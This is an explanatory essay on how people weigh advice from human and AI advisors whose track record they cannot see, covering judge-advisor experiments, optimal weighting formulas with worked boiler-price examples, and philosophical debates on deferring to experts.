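# How Much Weight to Give an AI Advisor Whose Track Record You Cannot See

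## What advice experiments measure

Research on advice taking studies whether people adopt advice, ignore it, or settle somewhere between it and what they already thought. Psychologists developed most of the methods with human advisors in the 1990s and have since applied them to algorithms and chatbots. AI systems have made it very common for people to have to act on an answer without knowing how often the system has been right about similar questions.

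Suppose a homeowner needs a new boiler. She guesses that the job should cost about £3,000, then asks a chatbot, which estimates £4,200. A plumber then offers to do the work for £3,900 if she accepts today. That is a bargain if the chatbot is right, but too expensive if her own guess is. She has to decide how far to adjust her estimate toward the chatbot's, even though she has never asked it about boilers before, knows nobody who has checked its prices, and will probably never find out what a fair price would have been.

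Researchers in this field call her the judge, the person who receives advice and makes the final decision. The chatbot is the advisor, which supplies an estimate or a recommendation. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, where they define an advisory AI as one that gives input and leaves the decision to a human. Their definition excludes a system that hired the plumber itself, or that would hire him unless she stepped in.

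### The judge-advisor experiment

Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the laboratory version of this situation. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains that earlier research on group decisions mostly studied equals who had to reach a joint answer, while research on individual decisions left other people out. Neither covered a patient listening to a doctor, where two people contribute but only one decides. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a judgement task, then withdrew the feedback and made advice available. Later researchers usually credit them with the formula that most of the field now uses.

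An experiment in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) illustrates the procedure. Thirty undergraduates answered 15 questions about the dates of historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal first opened. For each question, they typed a best estimate and low and high bounds meant to contain the true answer with 95% probability. They learned there would be a second round only after answering all 15 questions. The computer then repeated the questions, showing the student's first estimate (1905 in Yaniv's sample question) and the estimate of "advisor K" (1830). The student typed a final estimate, which could be the first one, the advisor's, or anything else.

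The computer drew advisor K's number at random from 50 answers that other students had given in an earlier study. The letter changed with each question to show that the advisor was a different person. Yaniv paid a bonus of one shekel, about 30 US cents, for every final estimate that was more accurate than average, and never showed anyone the correct answers.

The payment gives judges a reason to weight the advice by how accurate they think it is, but it may not remove their other reasons for using it. Harvey and Fischer model advice taking as a mixture of three motives: improving the judgement, accepting offered help, and sharing responsibility for a decision that might go wrong. A judge who moves towards the advice may have any of these motives, so the size of the move is an imperfect guide to how accurate she thinks the advisor is.

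Yaniv's bare set-up is typical. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies. In the usual laboratory case it describes, the judge receives advice, wanted or not, from an anonymous advisor they have never dealt with and won't deal with again, and decides within minutes. This partly resembles consulting an unfamiliar chatbot. The homeowner, though, asked for her advice. She also had her own guess before she asked, but many people who type a question into a chatbot do not, and without a first estimate we can't measure how far the advice moved them.

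### The weight on advice

Where a first estimate exists, the formula is short:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the student who first wrote 1905 and then saw 1830 settles on 1875, she has moved 30 years towards advice that was 75 years away, so the weight is (1875 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = −30 / −75 = 0.4. The weight would be 0 if she had kept 1905 and 1 if she had changed her answer to 1830. A weight of 0.5 would mean that she weighted the two opinions equally. Her final estimate can also be written as a weighted average, 0.6 × 1905 + 0.4 × 1830.

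This calculation does not use the true answer. The canal opened in 1869, so the student's move improved her estimate, but the weight would still have been 0.4 if the canal had opened in 1910 and the move had made her estimate worse. The right weight depends on how accurate the judge and the advisor each are.

The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the two are equal, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If they are nearly equal, a slip of the hand can produce an absurd value. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. Their 89 participants judged the shares of blue and orange in a moving display, marked the answer on a slider, saw a bot's recommendation, and marked the slider again. About a quarter of the weights fell below 0 or above 1, which Love and colleagues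 attributed largely to the imprecision of a computer mouse. (In Yaniv's experiment, where students typed in years, more than 95% of final estimates lay between the first estimate and the advice.) Researchers conventionally reset weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, but this can make it look as if many judges ignored the advice entirely or adopted it completely. Love and colleagues prefer to plot each person's shifts against the distance of the advice from the first estimate and use the slope of the line.

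A mean weight also doesn't show how judges used the advice on each question. These experiments tend to report a mean of roughly 0.3, which could come from judges who always move three tenths of the way toward the advice, or from judges who keep their own answer seven times out of ten and adopt the advice outright the other three. Distinguishing between the two requires looking at the full distribution of weights.

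The weight also captures little of the advice's effect when judge and advisor agree. If the homeowner guesses £3,000 and the chatbot answers £3,050, her estimate has little room to move toward the advice, yet she may become much more confident in it. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* instead measures how the judge's whole range of plausible answers changes, which picks up a gain in confidence that the best guess alone would miss.

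### Yes-or-no questions

Many questions people ask an AI system do not have a numerical answer. The homeowner, for example, might have asked only whether £3,900 was a fair price. *Is It Best to Have It All* (Chang, 2014) distinguishes judgement tasks, where the judge estimates a quantity, from choice tasks, where she picks among options. If there are only two options, she cannot move part of the way towards the advisor's answer, as she could with an estimate.

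One measure for choice tasks, which Treffenstädt describes as the usual one, is the share of final decisions that match the advice. But judge and advisor often agree from the start, and those cases count as matches even though the advice changed nothing. A better measure is how often the judge switches after the advisor disagrees with her. Suppose a judge answers 40 yes-or-no questions, the advisor agrees with her on 28 and disagrees on 12, and she switches on 3 of the 12. Her final answers match the advice on 31 of the 40 questions, or 78%, but her switching rate is 25%. The same behaviour can look deferential or stubborn depending on which figure a paper reports.

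A single yes-or-no question also yields very little information, because the judge either switches or doesn't, so estimating a switching rate takes many questions. Experimenters can learn more from each question by asking for confidence along with the choice. In *General method*, a chapter of Jaquiery's Oxford thesis, participants decide whether an event happened before or after a given year by clicking on one of two bars, higher up the bar if they feel surer. A participant who stays with "before" but clicks much lower after seeing the advice has taken some of it, but would not be counted in the switching rate.

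### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable, a definition Love and colleagues describe as dominant in the literature. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire that asks how far participants agree with a statement such as "I trust the agent". Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the advice. The homeowner may think poorly of chatbots and still pay the £3,900, because the house is cold and she has no other guidance. Many papers, including the one by Love and colleagues, call the weight on advice a behavioural measure of trust, but strictly speaking it measures reliance.

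Over-reliance is following advice that the judge should have rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that she should have followed. To count either, a researcher needs the correct answers as well as the judge's. Suppose that in the 12 disagreements, the advisor was right 7 times and the judge 5 times. Of her 3 switches, 2 were to a right answer and 1 was to a wrong one. That makes one case of over-reliance and five of under-reliance, because she kept her own answer on 5 questions where the advisor was right. So one person can do both in one session, and a low switching rate does not rule out over-reliance. Scoring by outcome is also somewhat unfair to the judge, who may have had very good reasons for rejecting an answer that happened to be right.

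### Accuracy, confidence, calibration and resolution

An advisor's accuracy is how often it is right or, for numerical estimates, how close it comes. Its expressed confidence is how sure it says it is or how sure it sounds, whether through a percentage, a phrase such as "I'm fairly certain", or a brisk manner. The two are easy to confuse because they often rise together. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out that in many early studies the more confident advisors also tended to be more accurate, which makes it hard to know whether the judges were responding to confidence or accuracy.

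Calibration and resolution are two measures of how well an advisor's confidence goes with its accuracy. Calibration is how closely the confidence an advisor expresses matches the share of its answers that are right. If it is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. Resolution is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An advisor can have either without the other, as two invented advisors, A and B, show. Each answers 100 questions and gets 70 right.

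| Advisor | Expressed confidence | Answers given | Answers right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| B | 99% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| B | 90% | 50 | 25 | 50% |

Advisor A is perfectly calibrated because it claims 70% confidence in each of its 100 answers and gets 70 right. But its confidence never varies, so it doesn't help a judge find the 30 wrong answers. Advisor B is also right 70% of the time, but it is badly calibrated. Its confidence averages about 95%, and the answers it gives at 90% are right only half the time. Yet B's confidence does help a judge find errors. If she has time to check half the answers, she would catch about 15 of A's 30 errors by picking at random, but 25 of B's 30 by checking every answer B gave at 90%.

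A common measure of resolution is the area under the ROC curve, which Jaquiery explains in *Psychology of advisor choice*, a later chapter of the thesis. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. At 0.5, confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and at 1 it separates them perfectly. Advisor A scores 0.5 and advisor B about 0.74.

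Despite B's favourable score, a judge can benefit from its resolution only if she knows that its "90%" really means 50%. To know that, she must have seen its answers marked or been told by someone who has. A judge who meets B for the first time will take "90%" at face value or discount it by guesswork.

### Observed record, reported record, no record

A judge's knowledge of an advisor's past depends heavily on outcome feedback, which means being told the correct answer after a decision. A judge who gets it repeatedly can score the advisor and has an observed record. In the experiment by Love and colleagues, the screen revealed the true proportion of colours after each trial. It also shaded the gaps between that proportion and each of the participant's first answer, the bot's recommendation and the participant's second answer, so that participants could easily see who had come closer. Yaniv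 and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, use the term reputation formation for what develops from such experience, and treat it separately from the weight people give an advisor they do not know.

Stated accuracy is a track record that someone reports to the judge. For example, a product page might state that a system answered 92% of test questions correctly, or an experimenter might announce a similar figure before the first question. Because the judge hasn't seen any of those answers, she has to trust both that the figure is correct and that the test questions resemble her own.

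Yaniv designed the experiment so that students had no track record by which to judge an advisor. The advisor changed with every question, and the students never saw the correct answers.

People easily mistake long familiarity with an advisor for knowledge of its track record. Someone who has asked a chatbot 500 questions and never learned whether the answers were right knows its tone and habits, but has no more of a track record to go on than a new user. Jaquiery's date-estimation experiments separate familiarity from feedback by having two groups get to know the same kinds of advisors, while showing only one group the correct answers along the way. Feedback on one's own performance doesn't provide a record of the advisor either. Harvey and Fischer trained their judges before showing them any advice, so the judges could learn how good they were at the task without learning how accurate any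 of the advice was.

Outside the laboratory, a user can often see the same system's track record on some tasks but not on others. A programmer who asks a chatbot for a few lines of code can run them and see at once whether they work, and after a month she has a fair idea of how often they do. If she then asks it what a boiler should cost, she has no such record to judge the answer by.

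## How much weight an advisor of unknown accuracy deserves

The right weight for a judge to give advice is the one that makes her final estimate as accurate as possible on average. Probability theory shows how to find it. If she knows how large her own errors and the advisor's tend to be, the calculation is short. With a chatbot whose record she has never seen, she knows at most the size of her own errors, but she can still work out a best weight and how much accuracy she loses by not having seen the record.

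### The best weight when errors are independent

Suppose the judge and the advisor both estimate a quantity, such as the price of a boiler. Assume their errors are unbiased, meaning that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and independent, meaning that the judge's error doesn't help predict the advisor's. The usual measure of the size of such errors is the variance, the average squared error. Its square root is the standard deviation.

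If the judge puts weight w on the advice, her final error is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the advisor's. Squaring this and taking the average gives

expected squared error = (1 − w)² × judge's variance + w² × advisor's variance

The product of the two errors drops out because it averages zero when errors are independent and unbiased. As w rises from 0, the first part shrinks and the second grows. The sum is smallest at

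best weight = judge's variance / (judge's variance + advisor's variance)

Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive the same formula in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* by finding the true value that would make the two estimates most likely. In their example, the judge's variance is three times the advisor's, so the advice deserves a weight of 75%. If the variances are equal, it deserves 50%.

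The judge's own variance is the numerator of the fraction, so the same advice deserves more weight from someone who is bad at the task. The weight never quite reaches zero. An advisor with four times the judge's variance still deserves a weight of 0.2, because its errors will sometimes cancel the judge's.

### An advisor that could be good or bad

A judge who doesn't know the advisor's variance has to average over its possible values. The variance appears only once in the formula for expected squared error, multiplied by w², so averaging replaces it with its expected value, both there and in the formula for the best weight.

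If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10, their variance is 100. If her advisor's errors are equally likely to have a standard deviation of 5 or 20, their variance is either 25 or 400, with an expected value of 212.5. The best fixed weight on the advice is then 100 / 312.5 = 0.32. If the judge knew which type of advisor she had, she would use a weight of 0.8 for the accurate one and 0.2 for the inaccurate one.

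| What the judge does | Expected squared error, accurate advisor | Expected squared error, inaccurate advisor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the advice outright | 25 | 400 | 212.5 |
| Ignores the advice | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Averages the two estimates | 31 | 125 | 78 |
| Uses a fixed weight of 0.32 | 49 | 87 | 68 |
| Knows the type and uses 0.8 or 0.2 | 20 | 80 | 50 |

Seeing the record lowers the judge's squared error from 68 to 50. Without it, she can still remove about a third of her squared error by giving the advice a modest weight, but adopting the advice outright more than doubles that error.

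The homeowner's case fits these numbers if one unit is £50. Her guesses then have a standard deviation of £500, and the chatbot's have a standard deviation of either £250 or £1,000. She guessed £3,000 and the chatbot answered £4,200. She would settle on £3,960 and accept the plumber's offer of £3,900 if she knew the chatbot was the accurate type, but would settle on £3,240 and turn him down if she knew it was the inaccurate type. Since she doesn't know which type it is, she gives its answer a weight of 0.32, settles on £3,384 and turns him down, though seeing its record might have changed her mind.

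A small chance of a terrible advisor can lower the best fixed weight a lot. Suppose the advisor's standard deviation is 5 with 95% probability and 100 with 5% probability. The expected variance is then about 524 and the best fixed weight is only 0.16, even though the advisor is almost certainly twice as precise as the judge. This bears on whether people are foolish to discount advice. *Context of advice*, another chapter of Jaquiery's thesis, argues that discounting may be a sensible default because advice can go wrong in ways that one's own opinion can't. An advisor may want to mislead, may put less effort into the question than the person affected by the answer, or may be misunderstood. Some of these dangers are remote in an experiment where the advice is another student's honest guess, but a judge who allows for them isn't miscalculating.

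### What a disagreement reveals

A fixed weight ignores how far the advice is from the judge's own estimate, which she can see without any track record. If both sets of errors are normally distributed, the gap between her estimate and the accurate advisor's has a variance of 100 + 25 = 125, or a standard deviation of about 11. With the inaccurate advisor, the standard deviation is about 22. A gap of 40 would be very unusual with the accurate advisor but fairly ordinary with the inaccurate one, so a judge who sees a gap that large should conclude that she probably has the inaccurate type.

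Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each type. The best weight is then 0.8 times the chance that the advisor is accurate plus 0.2 times the chance that it is not.

| Gap between the estimates | Chance that the advisor is the accurate type | Best weight | Distance the judge should move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 0.59 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 38% | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| 40 | 2% | 0.21 | 8.4 |

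The judge should move about as far for advice that is 40 away as for advice that is 20 away, because the extra distance also makes the advice less credible. The fixed weight of 0.32 is lower than most of these figures because it also has to cover large disagreements, which produce much of the squared error. A judge who adjusts her weight to the gap reduces her expected squared error from 68 to about 63, which is more than a quarter of what she would gain by seeing the record. For the homeowner, the gap of £1,200 is 24 units. At that distance, the chance that the chatbot is accurate falls to 26%, and its advice gets a weight of 0.36.

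In the example with a 5% chance of a terrible advisor, the gap is far more informative. The best weight falls from about 0.8 at a gap of 5 to almost zero at a gap of 60. The same arithmetic applies to a single advisor whose answers are usually good but occasionally very wrong.

Giving distant advice less weight makes sense only if the judge knows her own accuracy better than she knows the advisor's. If she is just as unsure about herself, a large gap between their estimates is equally good evidence that she is the one who is badly wrong, so the best weight stays at 0.5 whatever the distance. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave judges two, four or eight opinions and found that the judges greatly discounted the ones far from their own, which the researchers call egocentric trimming. Trimming is reasonable for a judge who knows the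 subject but much harder to defend for one who is guessing. Judges don't reliably trim, though. *Context of advice* describes studies in which distant advice had less influence than near advice, one in which it had more, and others in which advice at a moderate distance had the most.

### When to switch on a yes-or-no question

On a yes-or-no question, let c be the chance that the judge's own answer is right and a the chance that the advisor's is, and suppose again that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The advisor is right with probability proportional to a(1 − c), and the judge with probability proportional to c(1 − a). The first is larger whenever a is larger than c, so the judge should switch when the advisor's accuracy exceeds her confidence in her own answer.

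If she doesn't know a, she averages both expressions over its possible values. Both are linear in a, so the averages depend only on its expected value, and how uncertain she is about the advisor makes no further difference to this one decision. Suppose she is 65% confident, and the advisor is equally likely to be right 90% or 50% of the time. The advisor's expected accuracy is 70%, so she should switch, just as she would if she knew the advisor was right 70% of the time.

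It does affect how useful the record is. On questions like this one, she would be right 65% of the time if she kept her own answers and 70% if she always took the advisor's. If she knew the advisor's type, she would follow only the 90% advisor and be right 77.5% of the time.

A single disagreement on a yes-or-no question can't show that the advice is far off the way a gap of 40 between numerical estimates can. It does make it somewhat less likely that the advisor is 90% accurate, but the rule already accounts for that. Over many questions, the rate of agreement also becomes evidence about accuracy. The rule also assumes that the judge's confidence matches her accuracy. If she feels 80% sure but is right only 65% of the time in such cases, she'll reject advice she should have followed.

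### Errors that judge and advisor share

The homeowner may have based her guess on an old price guide that the chatbot also learned from. Their errors would then tend to go in the same direction. The measure of this is the covariance, the average product of the two errors, which is zero when they are independent. The formula becomes

best weight = (judge's variance − covariance) / (judge's variance + advisor's variance − 2 × covariance)

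When judge and advisor are equally accurate, shared errors make advice less useful. The best weight is still 0.5, but averaging cancels less of the error. When one is more accurate than the other, shared errors also push the best weight towards 0 or 1. In the 5-or-20 example, if the judge's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of either type of advisor, the best weights for a judge who knows the type change from 0.8 and 0.2 to exactly 1 and 0, so she should adopt the accurate advisor's estimate and ignore the inaccurate one's.

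Shared errors make advice less useful to a judge who doesn't know the advisor's type. Her best fixed weight falls to 0.2, and her expected squared error is 92.5, barely better than the 100 she gets by ignoring the advice. Plain averaging gives 109, which is worse than ignoring it. Shared errors also make the advisor's record more useful. Seeing it would lower her expected squared error by 30, to 62.5, compared with a reduction of 18 without shared errors.

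The switching rule for yes-or-no questions still holds. The chance that only the advisor is right is a minus the chance that both are right, and the chance that only the judge is right is c minus that same chance. So when the two disagree, the advisor is more likely to be right than the judge if a is larger than c, and less likely if a is smaller, provided that a is the advisor's accuracy on questions where the judge feels this sure.

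Agreement, however, is less reassuring when the judge and advisor share errors. If a 65%-accurate judge and a 70%-accurate advisor make independent errors, an answer they agree on is right 81% of the time. If they are instead both right on 60% of questions and both wrong on 25%, the figure falls to 71%. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, argue that people undervalue independent opinions that conflict and put some confidence in a consensus even when its opinions depend on one another, so they can end up more confident in their less accurate judgements.

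### Averaging, choosing and imperfect weighting

People guessing the price of a boiler don't work out variances, so simple rules are more realistic. The obvious ones are to average the two estimates or to pick the one that seems better.

Averaging two estimates helps when they fall on opposite sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll call bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. If a fair price for the boiler is £3,800, the homeowner's estimate of £3,000 is £800 too low and the chatbot's £4,200 is £400 too high, an average error of £600. The midpoint, £3,600, is only £200 out. If the fair price is £4,500, both estimates are too low, by £1,500 and £300, and the midpoint is out by £900, the same as their average error. So averaging can't do worse than the average of the two errors, and it does better whenever the estimates bracket the truth. Larrick and Soll found that people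 often mistakenly believe the average of two estimates is no more accurate than the typical estimate. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) notes that social influence weakens the benefit, because an average is less accurate when the estimates are no longer independent.

Soll and Larrick's 2009 PAR model compares averaging two estimates with choosing one of them. According to Bednarik and Schultze's summary, which strategy is more accurate depends on how much the judge and advisor differ in ability, how likely the judge is to detect the difference, and how much redundant information the two estimates contain. Averaging is usually more accurate, but choosing is better when one party is much better and the judge can easily tell which. Shared bias increases the advantage of choosing. Yet in Soll and Larrick's four experiments, judges chose one estimate outright in close to half the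 cases and averaged in only about a fifth.

Most of the remaining judgements were weighted averages, which the PAR model leaves out. Bednarik and Schultze added them, and allowed for a judge who misestimates the ratio of the advisor's variance to her own. The table applies their formulas to a judge whose own variance is 100 and who believes the ratio is three times its true value.

| Advisor's variance | Perfect weighting | Her imperfect weighting | Averaging | Choosing the one she thinks better |
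|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 27 | 31 | 25 |
| 50 | 33 | 44 | 38 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 63 | 50 | 100 |
| 400 | 80 | 88 | 125 | 100 |

Her weights are far from correct, but they never lead to a serious error. Choosing one estimate over the other does lead to one when the advisor's variance is 50, because she wrongly thinks she is better than the advisor and ignores advice that would have halved her error. Averaging is the safer rule when the two are close in ability, and it doesn't require her to judge who is better, but it becomes harmful when the advisor is much worse.

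According to Bednarik and Schultze, a judge who can only average or choose should average until one variance is three times the other, a ratio of about 1.7 in standard deviations, and choose the more accurate estimate beyond that. In the 5-or-20 example, the ratio is past this threshold with either advisor, so a judge who had seen the record would do better to choose. Without the record, the advisor's expected variance is 2.1 times her own, which is below the threshold, so averaging beats both adopting the advice and ignoring it.

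### How a novice can tell which expert to trust

All of these rules need some estimate of how accurate the advisor is. Philosophers have long asked whether a person who lacks expertise can have good grounds for one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls a version of this the novice/2-expert problem: two experts contradict each other, and a layperson has to decide which is more credible. He is responding to John Hardwig, a philosopher who holds that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. The sceptical case goes roughly as follows:

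1. A novice cannot check an expert's answers, because that takes the expertise she lacks.
2. If she can't check the answers, she has good reason to prefer one expert only if she has evidence about the experts themselves.
3. She cannot get or assess that evidence without expertise either.
4. So her trust in one expert over the other is blind.

Goldman largely grants that novices can't check experts' answers, and looks for evidence about the experts that a novice can use. He considers their arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings by qualified people (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes through the same list and argues that novices lack the expertise to use it properly.

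A novice can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but Goldman thinks she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. He adds that quick, smooth replies are a doubtful sign of expertise, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Levy thinks the whole test fails because a well-prepared debater will outperform any genuine expert who is not also a skilled debater.

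Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that agreement among experts can be worthless as evidence. Suppose expert X believes a claim, and the novice then learns that Y believes it too. Y's agreement should raise her confidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. A disciple who repeats whatever a guru says is certain to agree either way, so a thousand disciples add nothing to the guru's word. By the same reasoning, a second chatbot adds little if it learned its boiler prices from the same web pages as the first. Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), objects that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower can be informative in at least one case. If Y follows X because Y has seen X's record, Y's choice to follow X is evidence about X. Levy objects, more practically,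 that scientists have to rely on one another and that only someone who knows the field can tell when they do so too much.

A novice who relies on ratings and credentials still has to decide whose ratings to trust. An advisor's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The plumber gains if the homeowner thinks £3,900 is cheap, so the homeowner can use this kind of evidence at once. Levy replies that in public controversies each side accuses the other of corrupt motives, and that a novice can't tell whose motives distort their claims more.

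Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about experts, because she can sometimes check an answer later that she couldn't judge when it was given. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone there will be able to see. Likewise, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell when it starts working again. Many such problems have so many candidate solutions that an expert who repeatedly finds one that works is unlikely to be guessing. Once a novice has verified a few experts in this way, she can also give some credit to the people they train and recommend.

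Levy accepts that a visible result can settle some questions, but points out that it may not settle the one that matters. If a driver's new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Levy also argues more broadly that disputes with a clear, public record tend to end, so those that persist are the ones where the record is unclear or one side has deliberately obscured it.

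Levy's case is strongest for the controversies he mostly discusses, such as climate change and Covid policy, where organised dissenters have good reason to imitate the marks of expertise. Few people have tried to mislead the public about boiler prices. But his point about brake pads applies to much of what people ask a chatbot. The homeowner will find out whether the new boiler heats the house, but not whether the price was fair. She needs only a rough estimate of the chatbot's expected accuracy, and Goldman's weaker kinds of evidence can shift it slightly even when none of them would justify trusting an expert outright.

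### Weighing an expert's view or deferring to it

Some philosophers think people should defer to a genuine expert instead of weighing the expert's opinion against their own reasons. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) defends what she calls the pre-emption thesis, that an authority's believing something replaces a person's other reasons on the matter and is not simply added to them. Zagzebski thinks people may treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out themselves.

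Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls the main support for this view the Track Record Argument, which comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose that an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do on some range of questions. If I only give its answers extra weight, I'll sometimes overrule it, and in those cases I'll make mistakes at my own, higher rate. So I can match its accuracy only by following it every time. Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which a light is green 75% of the time. Rats learn to always predict green, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green about 75% of the time, which would make them right only 62.5% of the time if they chose those trials at random.

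Raz's argument assumes that the judge has no other relevant information, but her own confidence is often relevant. For example, an advisor might be right 80% of the time, while a judge is 95% confident on half the questions and 55% confident on the rest, and is right that often. She is right 75% of the time overall, so by Raz's argument she should defer, which would make her right 80% of the time. If she instead follows the switching rule, keeping her own answer when she is 95% confident and deferring otherwise, she is right 87.5% of the time. Lackey makes the same point without numbers, arguing that following the authority except when its answer is highly doubtful beats always following it. She adds that even if a person should always follow an authority, the authority's word would only need to outweigh the person's other reasons, not replace them.

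For numerical estimates, Raz's argument fails even when the judge has no idea which of her answers are good. In the 5-or-20 example, the accurate advisor has an expected squared error of 25. A judge who gives its estimate a weight of 0.8 lowers that error to 20, so she does better than the advisor by keeping a little of her own opinion.

Pre-emption also discards what a person can learn from agreement. Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), argues that the thesis gives problematic results when a person and an authority already share a belief. If the 65% judge and the 70% advisor independently reach the same answer, it is 81% likely to be right, but a judge who replaced her reasons with the advisor's word would be only 70% confident.

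Full deference is mathematically optimal in one situation, when the covariance equals the advisor's variance and the best weight is therefore exactly 1. This happens when the judge's estimate is the advisor's with extra error added, so she knows nothing that the advisor hasn't already taken into account. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Elga gives the example of a weather forecaster. When the forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, Elga does too. He has no instruments of his own, and adding his impression of the sky to a forecast that already reflects it would count the same evidence twice. This may be why the middle position defended in a later paper is attractive. *To preempt or not to preempt* argues that, as a general policy, people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them.

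In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren accepts pre-emption but thinks Zagzebski defends it badly, because she models experts on political authorities. A government can give people a reason to do something they previously had no reason to do. Keren thinks an expert can't similarly give people a reason to believe something they previously had no reason to believe. Zagzebski replies that an expert can.

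Deferring to an advisor with no visible record raises a problem that weighing its advice against your own evidence doesn't. Lackey asks how an authority's claim could ever strike someone as outrageous if she has set aside all her other evidence on the subject. Zagzebski answers with the case of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. The patient trusts the doctor less than she trusts her own belief that this is too many, so she stops treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient is still weighing the doctor's word against her own beliefs. When a judge can't see an advisor's record, that comparison is most of what she has to go on. In the 5-or-20 example, a gap of 40 between the advisor's estimate and her own makes it almost certain that the advisor is the inaccurate kind, but she can notice the gap only if she hasn't set her own estimate aside.

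## How much weight people give to human and AI advice

In judge-advisor experiments, people typically move a little over a third of the way from their own estimate to the advisor's. The average weight on advice was 0.39 in a meta-analysis of 53 articles, with 129 data sets and 17,296 participants.

The best predictor of how much weight participants gave to advice was how the advisor was described to them. The average weight was 32% when the description suggested poor advice (for example, "novice"), 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice (for example, "expert"). Participants' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. The gap between 32% and 37% is statistically borderline, so people may treat an advisor they know nothing about almost as warily as one they have reason to think is poor.

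These figures alone don't show that people use advice badly. In the 5-or-20 example, the best fixed weight for an advisor of unknown quality was 32%, so 37% could be about right. If the advisor is just another participant, though, neither person is likely to be more accurate than the other, and the best weight is about 50%. The 48% for good advisors is the hardest to defend, because an expert whose errors are half the size of the judge's deserves a weight of 80%.

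### What the average hides

The average weight is also a poor measure of how much judges gain from advice, because they can reach the same average in different ways. Suppose the judge and the advisor are equally accurate, each with an expected squared error of 100, and their errors are independent. A judge who gives every piece of advice a weight of 0.375 has an expected squared error of 53, barely worse than the 50 she would get by averaging the two estimates. A second judge keeps her own answer on 40% of questions, adopts the advice on 15%, and averages the two on the other 45%. Her average weight is also 0.375, but if she can't tell which estimate is better, her expected squared error is 77.5. She gains nothing on the 55% of questions where she picks one estimate, so she loses more than half of the benefit of the advice.

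In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues pooled more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Their model first estimates whether a judge declines the advice, adopts it or compromises, and then how far she moves if she compromises. Compromise was the most common response, and full adoption was relatively rare. But the mix varied widely between studies and between people, and in some studies judges declined advice more often than they compromised.

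### Seven artificial advisors

To show that people give advice too little weight, an experimenter has to know how much weight it deserved. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, calculated that weight for every trial. Participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second. Some dots drifted in a common direction and the rest moved at random. Participants marked the common direction on a circle and gave the probability that they were within 10 degrees of the truth. They then saw an advisor's answer and confidence, marked a final direction, and saw the true one. Each participant did this 54 times with each of seven advisors and earned more for accurate answers.

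The advisors were computer programs that Zonca and colleagues built from each participant's own results:

- Two differed from the participant in accuracy, one being right 20 percentage points more often and the other 20 points less often.
- Two were as accurate as the participant but 20 points more or less confident on average.
- Two were as accurate and as confident as the participant but differed in resolution. One's confidence tracked its accuracy closely and the other's didn't track it at all.
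- One matched the participant on all three measures.

The benchmark was a Bayesian model that used only the information available to the participant. It started each block with no assumptions about the advisor's accuracy, usual confidence or resolution, and updated its estimates of all three each time the true direction appeared. On every trial, it combined the two directions and the two confidence ratings with these estimates and what it had learned about the participant to find the most probable true direction. The best weight is the one that would have moved the participant's answer to that direction.

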